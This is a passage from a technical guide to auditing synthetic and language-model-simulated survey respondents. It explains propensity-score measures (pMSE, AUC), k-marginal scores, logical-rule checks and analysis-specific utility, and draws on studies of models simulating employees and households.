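6. Divide the pMSE by the value expected from a correct generator.

The Urban Institute's *Lesson 3*, a training page on synthetic data, illustrates the fourth step with penguin measurements. One real penguin gets a score of 0.32 and one synthetic penguin gets 0.64. Both scores are on the correct side of 0.5, but neither is close to 0 or 1. When the real and synthetic files are the same size, pMSE ranges from 0, when every score is 0.5, to 0.25, when every real record scores 0 and every synthetic record scores 1.

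In *Global Measures of Data Utility for Microdata Masked for Disclosure Limitation*, Woo, Reiter and colleagues (2009) developed the measure for real records that an agency has altered to protect privacy, for example by adding noise or swapping values between people. They compared it with measures based on clustering and cumulative distributions and, according to Snoke and colleagues, found it the most promising.

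The raw score has no obvious pass mark. *Privacy Protection for Youth Risk Behavior Using Bayesian Data Synthesis* (2022) reports an average pMSE of 0.009 for five partly synthetic versions of a youth survey as a sign of high utility, but cautions that the result depends on the classifier. Yet the simulated file in the running example scores only slightly higher, at 0.0113, even though its odds ratio is 76 and the real file's is 6. Snoke and colleagues made such scores easier to interpret by calculating the score to expect from a correct generator. Raab and colleagues showed that many other measures, including several for comparing tables, can be derived from propensity scores, and concluded that the choice of classifier matters more than the choice of measure.

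A logistic regression adds up a contribution from each answer and converts the sum into a probability. With main effects only, it has one contribution for a yes to A and one for a yes to B. In the running example, the simulated file has the right totals, so exactly half of the people who say yes to A are simulated, and the same is true of B. Neither answer helps to predict the label, so every score is 0.5 and the pMSE is 0.

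An interaction term adds an extra contribution for people who say yes to both questions. With this term, each cell's score equals the share of its records that are artificial, and the pMSE rises to the 0.0113 already calculated from the table. The table also includes the same file before its maker reweighted it to correct the totals, and a file of independent draws.

| Compared with the 1,000 real people | pMSE, main effects only | pMSE with the interaction | Interaction coefficient |
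|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated file | 0 | 0.0113 | +2.54 |
| Same file before reweighting | 0.0124 | 0.0198 | +2.54 |
| Independent draws | 0 | 0.0110 | −1.79 |

The first column measures only errors in totals, so an auditor cannot infer anything about associations from a low score there. The interaction coefficient is positive when the simulated association is too strong and negative when it is too weak. Here the simulated odds ratio divided by the real one is 76/6, or about 12.7, and the coefficient is the natural logarithm of that quotient. Reweighting does not change the coefficient because it does not change the odds ratio.

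### What a perfect simulation would score

Even a perfect file has a pMSE above zero, because a classifier always fits some chance differences between two files. For a logistic regression, Snoke and colleagues give the expected value under a correct generator as

(*k* − 1)(1 − *c*)²*c*/*N*

where *k* is the number of parameters in the classifier, including the intercept, *c* is the artificial share of the records and *N* is the total number of records. With files of equal size, this reduces to the formula already used for tables. A classifier with an intercept, A, B and their interaction has four parameters, one for each cell of the running example's table, so the simulated file's ratio is again 60.

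The formula needs a correction because a prompted language model was not fitted to the reference records. In a logistic regression, the expected pMSE is proportional to the variance of the differences between the two files' average answers and, if the regression includes interactions, between their average products of answers. Let *V* be the variance of one such answer or product across people, with *n*₁ real and *n*₂ simulated records.

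1. The averages from a fitted generator vary around the averages of the real file, so the difference has variance *V*/*n*₂.
2. A perfect model that nobody fitted to the file varies around the averages of the population, and so does the real sample. The difference has variance *V*/*n*₁ + *V*/*n*₂.
3. Dividing the second variance by the first gives (*n*₁ + *n*₂)/*n*₁, which equals 1/(1 − *c*).
4. Multiplying the original formula by this factor gives (*k* − 1)*c*(1 − *c*)/*N*.

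The same result also follows from the variance of the label, *c*(1 − *c*), because each irrelevant term in a regression accounts for about 1/*N* of that variance by chance.

The factor is 2 when the files are of equal size, so a perfect simulation, like a second sample of real people, will score about 2 on the agencies' scale. The running example's score of 60 becomes 30 on the corrected scale, which is still a clear failure. The factor also grows with the number of simulated respondents, who are easy to generate. If an auditor compares 1,000 real people with 10,000 simulated ones, the factor is 11, and a perfect simulation would typically exceed the agencies' limit of 10.

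One of the simulations by Snoke and colleagues confirms the factor of 2. They generated 5,000 "real" records with ten unrelated variables, then made synthetic records by drawing each variable independently, using its average and spread in the real sample. This generator matched the population, where the variables are uncorrelated, but did not reproduce the small chance correlations in the sample. Their classifier had ten main effects and 45 interactions. By the argument above, each main effect should contribute 1 and each interaction 2, for an average of 1.82. Over 1,000 repetitions, the average ratio was 1.81.

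Another adjustment is needed when the simulated respondents have the same profiles as the people in the reference file. The profile columns then match exactly and contribute nothing to the pMSE, so Snoke and colleagues count only the terms that involve at least one synthetic variable. With ten yes/no profile fields and ten yes/no answers, a classifier with all main effects and pairs has 210 terms besides the intercept. Of these, 55 involve only the profile, which leaves 155 to count. The classifier should still include the profile fields, because without them the test cannot detect wrong associations between profiles and answers.

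When samples are small and there are many questions, a simulated file can pass even if the classifier separates it perfectly from the real one. With files of equal size, pMSE cannot exceed 0.25, so the ratio cannot exceed 2*N*/(*k* − 1). If an auditor compares 100 real and 100 simulated people on 68 questions, with one term for each question, the highest possible ratio is 5.9, so any simulated file would pass a limit of 10. With 1,000 people in each file and terms for 20 yes/no questions and all their pairs, the highest possible ratio is 19.

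The human floor avoids most of these difficulties, as long as the auditor uses the same classifier as in the main comparison and groups of the same size as its files. If the ratios for real people do not average about 2, the formula is a poor approximation for that survey, and the auditor should rely on the floor alone.

### Logistic regression or a classification tree

A classification tree divides the records by one answer, then divides each group by another, and continues until further splits bring little improvement. A record's propensity score is the share of artificial records in its final group. Unlike a logistic regression, a tree can include interactions that nobody listed in advance.

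Snoke and colleagues compared classifiers on 8,721 records with 15 variables from the 2013 Scottish Health Survey. They made one synthetic file with regression models, one with trees and one with independent draws. The table gives the pMSE ratio for each.

| Classifier | File made with regression models | File made with trees | Independent draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, main effects only | 1.19 | 1.15 | 1.30 |
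| Logistic regression with all pairs | 1.05 | 2.33 | 18.5 |
| Classification tree | 1.01 | 0.93 | 2.47 |

With main effects only, the classifier hardly separates a file with no associations from two good ones, as expected from the running example. Adding pairwise interactions makes the missing associations obvious. The tree also ranks the independent draws last, but their ratio of 2.47 would pass the strictest limit Raab and colleagues suggest, 3.

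Trees give low ratios because they overfit. Many of their splits reflect chance differences, which raises the score of a good file as well as a bad one. In the simulations with ten variables, correct synthetic files had an average pMSE of about 0.02 with trees, about 30 times the average with logistic regression. When the real variables correlated at 0.3, independent draws had a ratio of 68 with logistic regression and 2.3 with trees. A pass mark for one classifier therefore can't be used for the other. Snoke and colleagues note that the ratio cannot exceed 2, however bad the file, in the extreme case where a tree has almost as many final groups as records.

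The tree did better in their other example, which used synthetic records of 40,857 Edinburgh households from the 1901 census. One synthesis method assumed normal distributions and produced impossible negative values for all the numeric variables, such as the number of rooms, while another used a transformation that avoided this. The logistic regression gave a ratio of 11 for the file with negative values and 67 for the other file, while the tree gave 34 and 11. A logistic regression that treats each variable as a number mostly compares averages, whereas a tree can split at zero and group all the households with negative values.

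Survey answers can cause the same problem. If a question has five ordered options and the simulated respondents never choose the first, a logistic regression with one term for the question may miss the difference. The auditor can instead use a separate term for every option except a reference option, but 20 such questions would need 80 main effects and 3,040 terms for interactions between pairs of questions.

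An ordinary tree, however, misses the fault in the running example because it chooses each split by how much it immediately improves the prediction. Splitting on A gives two groups that are each half simulated, and so does splitting on B. Neither split helps, so the tree makes no splits, every score is 0.5, and the pMSE is zero. Snoke and colleagues warn that a zero from a tree more likely reflects unsuitable settings than a perfect file. If the auditor forced a first split on A, a second split on B would reveal the fault. Among people who say no to A, 17% of those who say yes to B are simulated, compared with 56% of those who say no to B.

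This weakness matters most for files whose maker has adjusted every total to match the survey. A random forest, which averages many trees, is less vulnerable because it grows each tree on a random sample of the records. The totals no longer match exactly in these samples, so a tree is more likely to make the first split. Adding columns for pairs of answers, such as "yes to both", also helps.

Raab and colleagues recommend a classification tree for a single overall score. With ten survey variables, their logistic regression with all pairwise interactions had 753 parameters and took under two minutes to fit, but adding three-way interactions would have required more than 7,000 parameters. For simulated respondents, running both a pairwise logistic regression and a tree or forest is safer, because each can miss faults that the other detects.

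Trees have no fixed number of parameters, so the formula for the expected pMSE doesn't apply. The usual substitute is the average pMSE from repeatedly shuffling the labels at random and refitting the classifier. Shuffling divides one pool of records at random, so both groups vary by chance, as two independent samples of people do. A perfect simulation should therefore score about 1 against this benchmark, not 2. However, Snoke and colleagues report that for logistic regression their shuffled values agreed with the formula for a fitted generator, which gives half the value expected from shuffling when the files are the same size. An auditor can test how a particular program scales the result by comparing two groups of real people and checking whether the ratio averages 1 or 2.

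Shuffling is useful for other measures too. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared the factor structure of real and simulated answers, meaning which questions vary together as if they measured the same trait. On a work engagement scale, similarity averaged 0.86, where 1 is a perfect match. But it still averaged 0.76 after they shuffled the question labels, which destroys any real correspondence. Ten of the 37 language models did no better than chance on this scale.

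### Locating the fault

A large pMSE shows that two files differ but not where. The coefficients of a logistic regression or the splits of a tree can help locate the differences, as they do in the running example. The 2017 guidelines by Raab and colleagues mention using coefficients this way.

Coefficients are easy to misread, though. When the classifier for the running example includes the interaction, the coefficients for A and B are −0.75 and −1.85, although both totals are exactly right. Each coefficient describes only the people who say no to the other question. With hundreds of terms, some will also be large by chance. By 2021, Raab and colleagues had concluded that the effect of individual variables is hard to identify from either coefficients or trees. They recommend going back to the tables for single questions and pairs.

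The auditor can also remove one question at a time from the classifier and see how far the pMSE falls. A large drop suggests that the simulated answers to that question are wrong, either on their own or in combination with other answers. Another check is to sort the records by propensity score. Real people with the lowest scores gave answers that are rare in the simulation, and simulated respondents with the highest scores gave answers that are rare among real people. In the running example, people who say no to A and yes to B have the lowest scores, because there are 100 of them in the survey and only 20 in the simulation.

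### Thirty-seven language models and 263 employees

Published audits of simulated respondents do not seem to report pMSE. In the closest test, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė used the AUC (area under the curve) to measure how well a classifier separates simulated records from real ones. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen simulated respondent gets a higher propensity score than a randomly chosen real person, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The auditor should calculate it on records that the classifier was not trained on, because overfitting raises the AUC on the training records even when the simulated and real files match.

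The pMSE ratio shows whether the real and simulated files differ by more than chance, and the AUC measures how well the classifier separates individual records. In the running example, the ratio is 60 with 1,000 people in each file, so the difference between the files is far too large to be chance. The AUC is only 0.59, so a record's two answers are weak evidence of whether it is simulated.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė used a logistic regression and a random forest and averaged their AUCs on held-out records. The 37 language models that simulated the Lithuanian employees included Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The next table shows the AUC beside the study's combined score, on which higher is better.

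| File | AUC | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian copula fitted to all employees | 0.39 | 0.94 |
| Multivariate normal distribution fitted to all employees | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Independent draws | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Average answers of the employee's demographic group | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Average answers of the five most similar employees | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| Middle option for every question | 0.99 | 0.10 |
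| Median language model | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| Best language model on the combined score, MiniMax M3 | 0.98 | 0.81 |

The classifiers distinguished every language model's simulated employees from the real ones almost perfectly, with AUCs from 0.97 to 1.00. The simulated employees were as easy to identify as people who choose the middle option 68 times in a row. MiniMax M3's were also easy to identify, even though its combined score matched the 0.82 of a copula fitted only to employees outside the test sample.

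The two statistical generators at the top of the table had an advantage because the researchers fitted them to the same employees that the classifiers had to recognize. An AUC of 0.39 is no better than 0.5 here, since it means that the patterns in the training records did not hold in the remaining records. The study reports no AUC for the copula fitted to other employees, or for one group of employees against another. Comparisons between two random groups of real people should average about 0.5, but with samples this small, a single comparison could give a noticeably different value.

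The AUC of 0.68 for independent draws is surprisingly low, since that file has no associations between answers. Averaging the two classifiers may explain it. A logistic regression without interactions would score about 0.5 on such a file, because the totals are right. If the researchers used that kind, the random forest must have scored about 0.86. An auditor should report each classifier's AUC separately.

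Most of the differences that let the classifier detect the language models' files were probably visible without looking at associations. A file with perfect totals and no associations got 0.68, while files with much more realistic associations got 0.99. The language models' single-question distributions were clearly wrong. On the job performance and engagement scales, their answers to a typical item had only about half the human standard deviation. In a subset of six models, the simulated employees chose an end point of the scale 4% of the time, compared with 27% for real employees. Over 68 questions, that is about 3 extreme answers for a simulated employee and 18 for a real one, so counting extreme answers would identify many of the simulated employees.

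A long questionnaire makes simulated respondents even easier to tell from real ones, because small errors add up. Suppose a model's average answer is off by 0.4 standard deviations on every question, and the answers are unrelated and roughly normal. A classifier can then reach an AUC of 0.61 with one question, 0.74 with five, and 0.99 with 68. AUCs from questionnaires of different lengths are therefore not comparable.

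### What near-perfect separation leaves open

A critic could object that the test is too easy to fail. If the classifier relies on a narrow spread of answers or a trivial clue, such as missing answers, its success is weak evidence about whether the file is useful. If 46% of real people skip at least one question and the simulated respondents never skip any, a classifier that uses only whether a respondent skipped a question will reach an AUC of 0.73.

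The Lithuanian results partly support the objection. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė used each simulated file to fit a regression that predicts job performance from engagement and attitudes to change, then tested its predictions on real employees. The same regression fitted to real employees explained 28% of the variation. Four of the 37 language models matched that figure, but for 20 of them, including MiniMax M3, the predictions were worse than giving everyone the average. The AUC was close to 1 for every file, so it could not have shown which ones were useful for this purpose.

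Simulated employees also reproduced some group differences well, despite being easy to tell from real ones. When the researchers changed a profile from non-manager to manager or the reverse, the answers moved by 0.49 human standard deviations on average, while real managers and non-managers differed by 0.46. Nearly all the changes were in the right direction.

Someone who needs only the share of people who give each answer doesn't need individual records to look real. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* proves that the best weighted average of *n* real interviews and a language model's estimate is as accurate as *n* + *r* real interviews, where *r* is the number of real interviews that would match the accuracy of the model's estimate alone. For example, if the model's estimate is as accurate as 25 real interviews, combining it with 100 real interviews gives the accuracy of 125. This holds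 even if a classifier can identify every simulated respondent, although choosing the right weight requires a good estimate of the model's usual error.

The AUC is therefore a poor pass mark for usefulness, and the test's main use is diagnosis. An auditor who finds a trivial clue can remove it and run the classifier again. For example, if the simulated respondents avoid the ends of the scale, the auditor can merge "agree" with "strongly agree" and "disagree" with "strongly disagree" in both files. If the AUC then drops close to the human floor, the shortage of extreme answers was the main fault, and the file may still suit analyses that do not depend on them. If the AUC stays high, the files differ in some other way. Testing five or ten questions at a time also keeps the AUC far enough from 1 to show which parts of the questionnaire are simulated worst.

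Prompting can widen the narrow spread of answers that helps a classifier identify simulated respondents without repairing the associations between questions. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė told six models to use the full scale and to answer with the natural variability of a real person. The standard deviation of a simulated employee's answers across the questionnaire rose from 0.82 to 0.99, against 1.19 for real employees, and the share of extreme answers rose from 4% to 10%. But the score for correlations between questions fell slightly, from 0.68 to 0.66. Showing the models the complete answers of three real employees changed almost nothing.

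One item, "I don't like changes", shows how simulated answers can still differ from real ones after the obvious clue is removed. The researchers collected 20 answers for each of 30 employees from 31 models. On average, a model's answers correlated at only 0.05 with those of the employees it was simulating, but at −0.72 with a profile field in which employees had rated how relevant the changes at work were to them personally. The models treated people who found the changes irrelevant as people who dislike change. Among all the real employees, the rating's correlation with the item was only −0.14.

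Gemini 3 Flash used all five options on this item, and the standard deviation between its simulated employees was 0.95, compared with 0.83 for the real ones. But its answers correlated at −0.94 with the relevance rating and at −0.10 with the employees' own answers. A classifier that includes the rating, the answer and their interaction could detect the exaggerated link between rating and answer even if the model reproduced the spread of answers perfectly.

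## Counts for combinations of three or more answers

A simulation can match every two-way table and still be badly wrong. For example, suppose real people answer three yes/no questions and give all eight possible patterns equally often. A simulation that produces only the four patterns with an even number of yeses, each equally often, would match every two-way table but miss the other four patterns entirely.

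| Answers to A, B and C | Real people | Simulated respondents |
|---|---|---|
| No, no, no | 12.5% | 25% |
| Yes, yes, no | 12.5% | 25% |
| Yes, no, yes | 12.5% | 25% |
| No, yes, yes | 12.5% | 25% |
| Yes, no, no | 12.5% | 0% |
| No, yes, no | 12.5% | 0% |
| No, no, yes | 12.5% | 0% |
| Yes, yes, yes | 12.5% | 0% |

In both files, half the people say yes to each question, and the two-way table for any pair of questions has 25% of people in each of its four cells. All correlations and Cronbach's alpha are therefore zero in both files. Yet half of the real patterns never occur in the simulation, and the total variation distance between the two files over the eight patterns is 50%.

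A classifier can also miss the fault. A logistic regression with all pairwise interactions gives a pMSE of zero, which rises to 0.083 only when the model includes a three-way interaction. An ordinary classification tree would have to make two useless splits before a third one helped.

Real answers seldom follow such a neat pattern, but they could follow a milder version. Suppose half of a population votes left and half votes right, and half of each group has a degree. Among left voters, 80% of graduates and 60% of non-graduates worry about climate change. Among right voters, the figures are 20% and 40%. Overall, half of graduates and half of non-graduates worry, so education and worry look unrelated. A simulation in which 70% of left voters and 30% of right voters worry, whatever their education, matches all three two-way tables. But in that simulation 30% of right-voting graduates worry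 instead of 20%, and the total variation over the three answers is 10%.

### Scoring many small tables

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run synthetic data competitions and scored the entries with tables of several variables. *SDNist* (Lothe, Task and colleagues, 2022) describes NIST's *k*-marginal score, where *k* is the number of variables in each table.

1. Pick *k* variables at random.
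2. Calculate the share of records with each combination of their values, in the real file and in the artificial one.
3. Calculate the total variation between the two tables.
4. Repeat this for many random sets of variables and average the results.
5. Rescale the average so that 1,000 means identical tables and 0 means tables with no combination in common.

The simulation in the example scores 1,000 with *k* = 2 and 500 with *k* = 3. Lothe and colleagues favour two or three variables because analysts seldom use more at once. *Source code for synthgauge.metrics.nist*, from the Data Science Campus at the UK's ONS, defaults to the competition settings of 100 random three-way tables and 100 bins for each numeric variable. With those settings, three numeric variables make a table of a million cells, so an auditor with an ordinary survey needs far fewer bins.

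Scoring a random selection of tables suits files with very many variables. A file with 250 variables has about 2.6 million three-way tables, but a survey with 20 questions has only 1,140, and a computer can score them all. A random selection of 100 would include any particular table only about 9% of the time. As with pairs, the auditor should list the worst tables as well as the average score. If one of the 1,140 tables had a total variation of 50% and the rest were perfect, the average score would fall by less than half a point out of 1,000.

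No choice of *k* is completely safe, because the example extends to any number of questions. With four questions, a population might give all 16 answer patterns equally often, while a simulation gives only the eight with an even number of yeses, also equally often. Every three-way table would match, but the total variation distance between the two would still be 50%.

The k-marginal score is hard to interpret without a benchmark. On two sets of records from the American Community Survey, Lothe and colleagues found that a random 1% of the real records scored 572 on one set and 590 on the other, a random 10% scored 831 and 839, and half scored 940 and 944. Sen, Task and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse Community Data for Benchmarking Data Privacy Algorithms*, therefore convert scores into equivalent sample sizes, as Little and colleagues did. One file made with decision trees scored 935, equivalent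 to a sample of about 40% of the real records. Another, from a generator that adds privacy noise, scored 969 but was equivalent to a sample of only 10%. The two files probably contained different variables, and a given score is easier to reach with some variables than with others.

As a baseline, the Gaussian copula was hard to beat on the Lithuanian attitude scales but did badly on census-type records. In the archive of artificial files that accompanies NIST's *CRC Research Acceleration Bundle*, copula files from two teams were each equivalent to a 1% sample. In *Evaluation of Noise Infusion for Large-Scale Demographic Sample Survey (SDRN)*, Task (2025) tested generators on 50 variables from a US survey of people with doctorates. The copula removed most of the structure visible in plots of the data, while decision trees kept it. For a questionnaire with many unordered categories and skipped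 questions, an auditor should use decision trees as the statistical baseline, because beating a copula on such data proves little.

### How many questions a table can hold

Larger tables can show more kinds of fault but spread the same people over more cells. For two samples of *n* real people and a table of *c* equally common cells, the expected total variation is roughly

0.56 × √((*c* − 1)/*n*)

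This is the human floor. The formula's result is too high when cells average fewer than about two people, and the next table allows for that.

| Questions in the table | Cells | 100 people per file | 1,000 people per file | 10,000 people per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three with two options | 8 | 15% | 5% | 1.5% |
| Four with two options | 16 | 22% | 7% | 2% |
| Two with five options | 25 | 27% | 9% | 3% |
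| Three with three options | 27 | 28% | 9% | 3% |
| Three with five options | 125 | 57% | 20% | 6% |
| Four with five options | 625 | 86% | 43% | 14% |

With 100 people in each file, two samples of real people would disagree on more than half of a three-way table of five-option questions, so the score could reveal only very large faults. Keeping this floor of disagreement between real samples at 10% requires about 32 people per cell, so a survey of 1,000 people supports tables of about 30 cells. That is enough for four yes/no questions or two five-option ones. Merging the extreme options with their neighbours, as in the classifier test, cuts a three-way table from 125 cells to 27, which 1,000 people can support. The merged table would hide a shortage of extreme answers, but the single-question measures already detect this.

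In real surveys, some cells are much fuller than others, which lowers the floor, so the auditor should still measure the floor directly. For its own benchmark, NIST provides 2018 records of a second group of real people from the same areas as the 2019 records. No one appears in both sets.

Some groups of people fill more cells than others. Sen and colleagues define a dispersal ratio, which is the number of occupied cells after adding a variable to a table divided by the number before. The ratio is 1 if the existing variables already determine the new one, and can be as high as the new variable's number of options if it is unrelated to them. A group whose answers are only loosely related is therefore spread over many cells with few people in each, even if the group is large. When Sen and colleagues used four-way tables to score the four largest groups by race and sex separately, the more scattered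 groups generally had worse scores, although some generators did about equally well for all four. An overall score can hide these differences, so the main demographic groups are worth scoring separately where the sample is large enough.

The number of occupied cells is also a useful check. Simulated respondents whose answers are too closely related will fall into fewer combinations than real people do. In the three-question example, real people occupy eight cells and simulated respondents occupy four. The two files must be the same size for a fair comparison.

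When tables become too sparse, the auditor can look for similar people instead of identical ones. To compute Higher Order Conjunction, a measure Lothe and colleagues describe, the auditor picks a real person at random and sets a random range around that person's value on every variable. The auditor then finds the percentage of records in each file that fall within all the ranges, and averages the difference between the two percentages over many people. On a questionnaire with five-point scales, the auditor might count everyone whose answers are all within one point of the chosen person's.

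### Records that break logical rules

Some combinations should have a count of zero, such as a child with a retirement pension. An auditor can list these combinations and count the simulated records that contain them, even without a reference survey. Where real records exist, it helps to check the list against them first, since a combination that often appears in real records does not belong on it.

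Many statistical generators fail this check because they use no information about what the variables mean. Among the files that Sen and colleagues examined, one from the neural network CTGAN broke constraints on children and housing. They give a seven-year-old widow and an inmate who owns her jail as examples of such records. Press found impossible pairs of answers among his synthetic Texans, such as a married four-year-old. He removed every record that contained one, about 3% of the file, and the median error in the two-way tables stayed almost unchanged at about 5%.

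A record can be impossible even when every pair of answers in it is possible. A 30-year-old can have a 20-year-old stepchild, a 30-year-old can have a biological child, and a biological child can be 20. But a 30-year-old with a 20-year-old biological child would have become a parent at ten. Rules of this kind involve three or more variables, so checking pairs cannot detect violations.

Language models encode a good deal about which combinations of traits are plausible, so they tend to produce few violations. A low count of violations is therefore weak evidence of a good simulation. *LLMSynthor* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2025) tested generators on invented shopping records with three rules about implausible purchases, such as teenagers spending huge sums on food. About 0.6% of the reference records broke a rule, while none of the records from a language model prompted with examples did.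 Yet the total variation distance between that model's distribution of product categories and the reference distribution was 44%.

The shopping rules describe events that are unlikely but possible, and surveys have many similar cases. Some people oppose a tax but want the spending it pays for, or agree with both a statement and its opposite. A simulation with no such people is too consistent. It should produce these unlikely combinations as often as real people do.

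### Queries on simulated households

If the main users of a file care about a few particular combinations, the auditor can count those directly. Tang and colleagues did this with about 15,000 South Carolina households from the American Community Survey. They chose 16 queries that interest policymakers, such as the share of households with several generations, and grouped them under six headings.

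The LLMSynthor method gives a language model target tables for the population and builds the file in rounds, rather than asking the model to answer as one person after another. In each round, the method compares the file so far with the targets, and the model then proposes which kinds of record to add and how many. The model was GPT-4.1-nano, a small model from 2025.

The next table gives the average relative error on the queries, where 0.25 means an estimate is off by a quarter of the true value. The other three methods are statistical generators designed for populations.

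| | Tensor factorization | Hierarchical model | Neural network | LLMSynthor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| Employment | 1.02 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Equity | 5.79 | 4.23 | 5.49 | 0.25 |
| Household | 2.34 | 2.01 | 2.06 | 0.13 |
| Mobility | 1.47 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Vulnerability | 0.86 | 0.91 | 1.06 | 0.37 |
| **Households that break a rule** | 73.9% | 57.8% | 96.8% | 13.3% |

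LLMSynthor has the lowest error in five of the six groups. Tang and colleagues write that it is best in all six, but in their own results the neural network has a lower error on mobility. LLMSynthor's households also break the rules far less often, although a rate of 13.3% is still high given that no real household breaks any. The most common violations by individuals were jobs or education that didn't fit the person's age.

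Errors of 13% to 37% are large compared with the human floor. For a group that makes up 10% of households, two random samples of 15,000 households would typically differ by only about 3% of the group's size. The researchers also gave LLMSynthor target tables derived from the real households, which ordinary simulated respondents don't have. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a language model can turn known tables into fairly plausible households, but not that it can produce accurate tables itself.

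### What older models knew about population shares

Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, tested that knowledge directly. They wrote 169 tasks based on ten US datasets on subjects including health, education, crime and personal finance. In 75 tasks, the model had to give the distribution of one variable for people with a certain characteristic, such as marijuana use by age. In the other 94, it had to give the probability of a yes/no outcome for people with a combination of two to five characteristics, such as the chance that a 45-year-old non-smoking woman with a given body mass index has diabetes.

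Many of these combinations contain too few people for a reliable count. For the harder tasks, Plečko and colleagues therefore fitted a prediction model to each survey and treated its estimates as the true shares. An auditor can do the same when a combination has too few people, but any errors in the prediction model will carry over into the estimates.

A language model scored 100 if its answers were as close to the truth as a resample of the survey, and 0 if they were no closer than a guess of equal shares. For yes/no outcomes, the comparison for 0 was always giving the more common answer if that was closer than equal shares. For example, if 30% of a group has some condition, a guess of equal shares (50%) misses by 20 points. A model that estimates 40% misses by half as much, so it scores about 50.

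When the researchers posed each question as if to one person and used the model's probabilities for the possible answers, the best scores were 22 on the easier tasks and 17 on the harder ones. Asking the model directly for the probability raised the best scores to 41 and 33. On a subset of the harder tasks, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did better than the open-weight models. But giving every group the overall population share, which ignores how groups differ, scored 46, and no model clearly beat that. Web access did not help GPT-4.1 on eleven tasks where it had scored zero.

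The models tested are old, however. The open-weight ones included Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Mistral 7B, and even GPT-4.1 and o4-mini date from early 2025. The scores are weak evidence of how well the much stronger models of late 2026 would perform. Comparing a simulation with the overall share is still useful for any model, because a simulation that is no more accurate than the overall share has gained nothing from using people's characteristics.

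### Building joint answers from a model's probabilities

Wu and Xiao looked at what happens when a simulator combines such probabilities, in their case from the decision model Jev, into whole respondents.

Jev's accuracy was uneven even on single questions. It was within two points of the survey on medical debt, but it put the share with a retirement account at 69.7% instead of 56.4%. It put the share who see men and women as similar in their approach to parenting at 57.0% instead of 33.5%, and this 23.5-point error was the largest among the six questions.

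Wu and Xiao then built combinations of three answers. For the overlap between credit-card debt and car loans, where Jev's estimate was far too low, they took the real share of people with investments and asked Jev how likely people with and without investments were to have each debt. They used both separate completion, which predicts each debt from investments alone, and sequential completion, which predicts the car loan from investments and the credit-card answer together. Multiplying the probabilities for each of the eight combinations gives the share of people who have it, without the sampling noise that comes from generating respondents.

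| | Survey | Separate completion | Sequential completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-card debt | 52.1% | 43.7% | 43.7% |
| Car loan | 40.6% | 38.1% | 30.6% |
| Both debts | 28.0% | 16.9% | 16.1% |
| Odds ratio between the debts | 3.28 | 1.04 | 1.69 |
| Total variation over eight combinations | 0 | 15.3% | 13.5% |

Sequential completion improved the association and the total variation, but it made the estimated share with both debts slightly less accurate because the share with a car loan fell so much. Someone simulating financial hardship would miss more than two-fifths of the people with both debts. Most of that error comes from the incorrect shares for each debt. Reweighting the sequential file to the true shares for each debt would raise the estimated share with both to about 24%, and the remaining error of four points comes from the weak association.

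Giving the model an earlier answer therefore does not reliably fix the problem. In another case, about race relations, it raised the total variation from 23.1% to 30.7% and made the association far too strong, with an odds ratio of 0.08 instead of 0.60. In a third, people with retirement accounts in the survey were less likely to have medical debt (odds ratio 0.48), but sequential completion nearly erased the link (0.97).

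### Asking the questions in both orders

Wu and Xiao also describe a check that needs no human answers to the questions being simulated. A simulator can generate B before C or C before B. If the model's probabilities all describe the same population, both orders must give the same joint distribution. The following invented example shows a model that fails this check.

| | B first, then C | C first, then B |
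|---|---|---|
| Yes to B, yes to C | 30% | 35% |
| Yes to B, no to C | 20% | 20% |
| No to B, yes to C | 10% | 15% |
| No to B, no to C | 40% | 30% |

The total variation between the two columns is 10%, so at least one of them must be wrong by 5% or more. If both were less than 5% from the truth, they would be less than 10% apart. Whatever the truth is, at least one order is wrong by at least half the difference.

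For the debts, the two orders differed by 8.8%, so at least one had an error of 4.4% or more. For race relations, they differed by 11.9%, which implies an error of at least 6.0%. The actual errors for race relations were 30.7% in one order and 24.2% in the other, so the minimum can be far below the real error. The check also doesn't show which order is better, because that requires data from people who answered both questions.

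An auditor can apply the same check to ordinary simulated respondents by running the questionnaire twice with the questions in different orders. Two files of 1,000 respondents will differ by up to about 5% over eight combinations by chance, so the auditor should compare the difference between these runs with the difference between two runs in the same order. Real people's answers also depend somewhat on question order, so a small difference may be realistic if the prompt presents the questions as a questionnaire. Wu and Xiao avoided this problem by asking Jev to predict answers that people had already recorded in the survey.

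The two orders can agree and share the same error, so agreement is not evidence of accuracy. Separate completion always passes this check because it predicts each answer without using the other, but it was still wrong by 23.1% on race relations. A file made with a separate call for every question will pass for the same reason.

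## Repeating the analyses the data would be used for

The tests so far compare tables or whole files, regardless of how the data will be used. Most users of a survey want something narrower, such as the difference in support for a policy between two groups, a regression coefficient, or a score that adds up several answers. An auditor can measure the simulated file's specific utility by running the same analysis on the real and simulated records and comparing the results.

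In the running example, 67% of the real people who say yes to A also say yes to B, compared with 25% of those who say no to A, a gap of 42 percentage points. Among the simulated respondents, the shares are 80% and 5%, a gap of 75 points. Anyone using the simulated file would get the direction of the relationship right but find a gap nearly double the real one.

A regression of B on A gives the same two gaps, because its slope is the covariance of the two answers divided by the variance of A. Hou and Wang derive a general formula for the error in a simulated slope. With one predictor, it is

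slope error = (covariance error − real slope × predictor variance error) / simulated predictor variance

The variance of A is 0.24 in both files, but the covariance is 0.10 in the real file and 0.18 in the simulated one, so the error in the slope is 0.08/0.24, or 33 points. Variance also adds no error when the predictor is a profile field copied from the survey, but it does when the predictor is a generated answer with too little spread. For example, a simulation with the right covariance but half the real variance would have a slope twice the real one.

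### Scoring one estimate

Agencies usually compare confidence intervals as well as estimates. Confidence interval overlap (CIO) is the length of the overlap as a share of each interval, averaged over the two. If the real interval runs from *l*₁ to *u*₁ and the simulated one from *l*₂ to *u*₂, the overlap is

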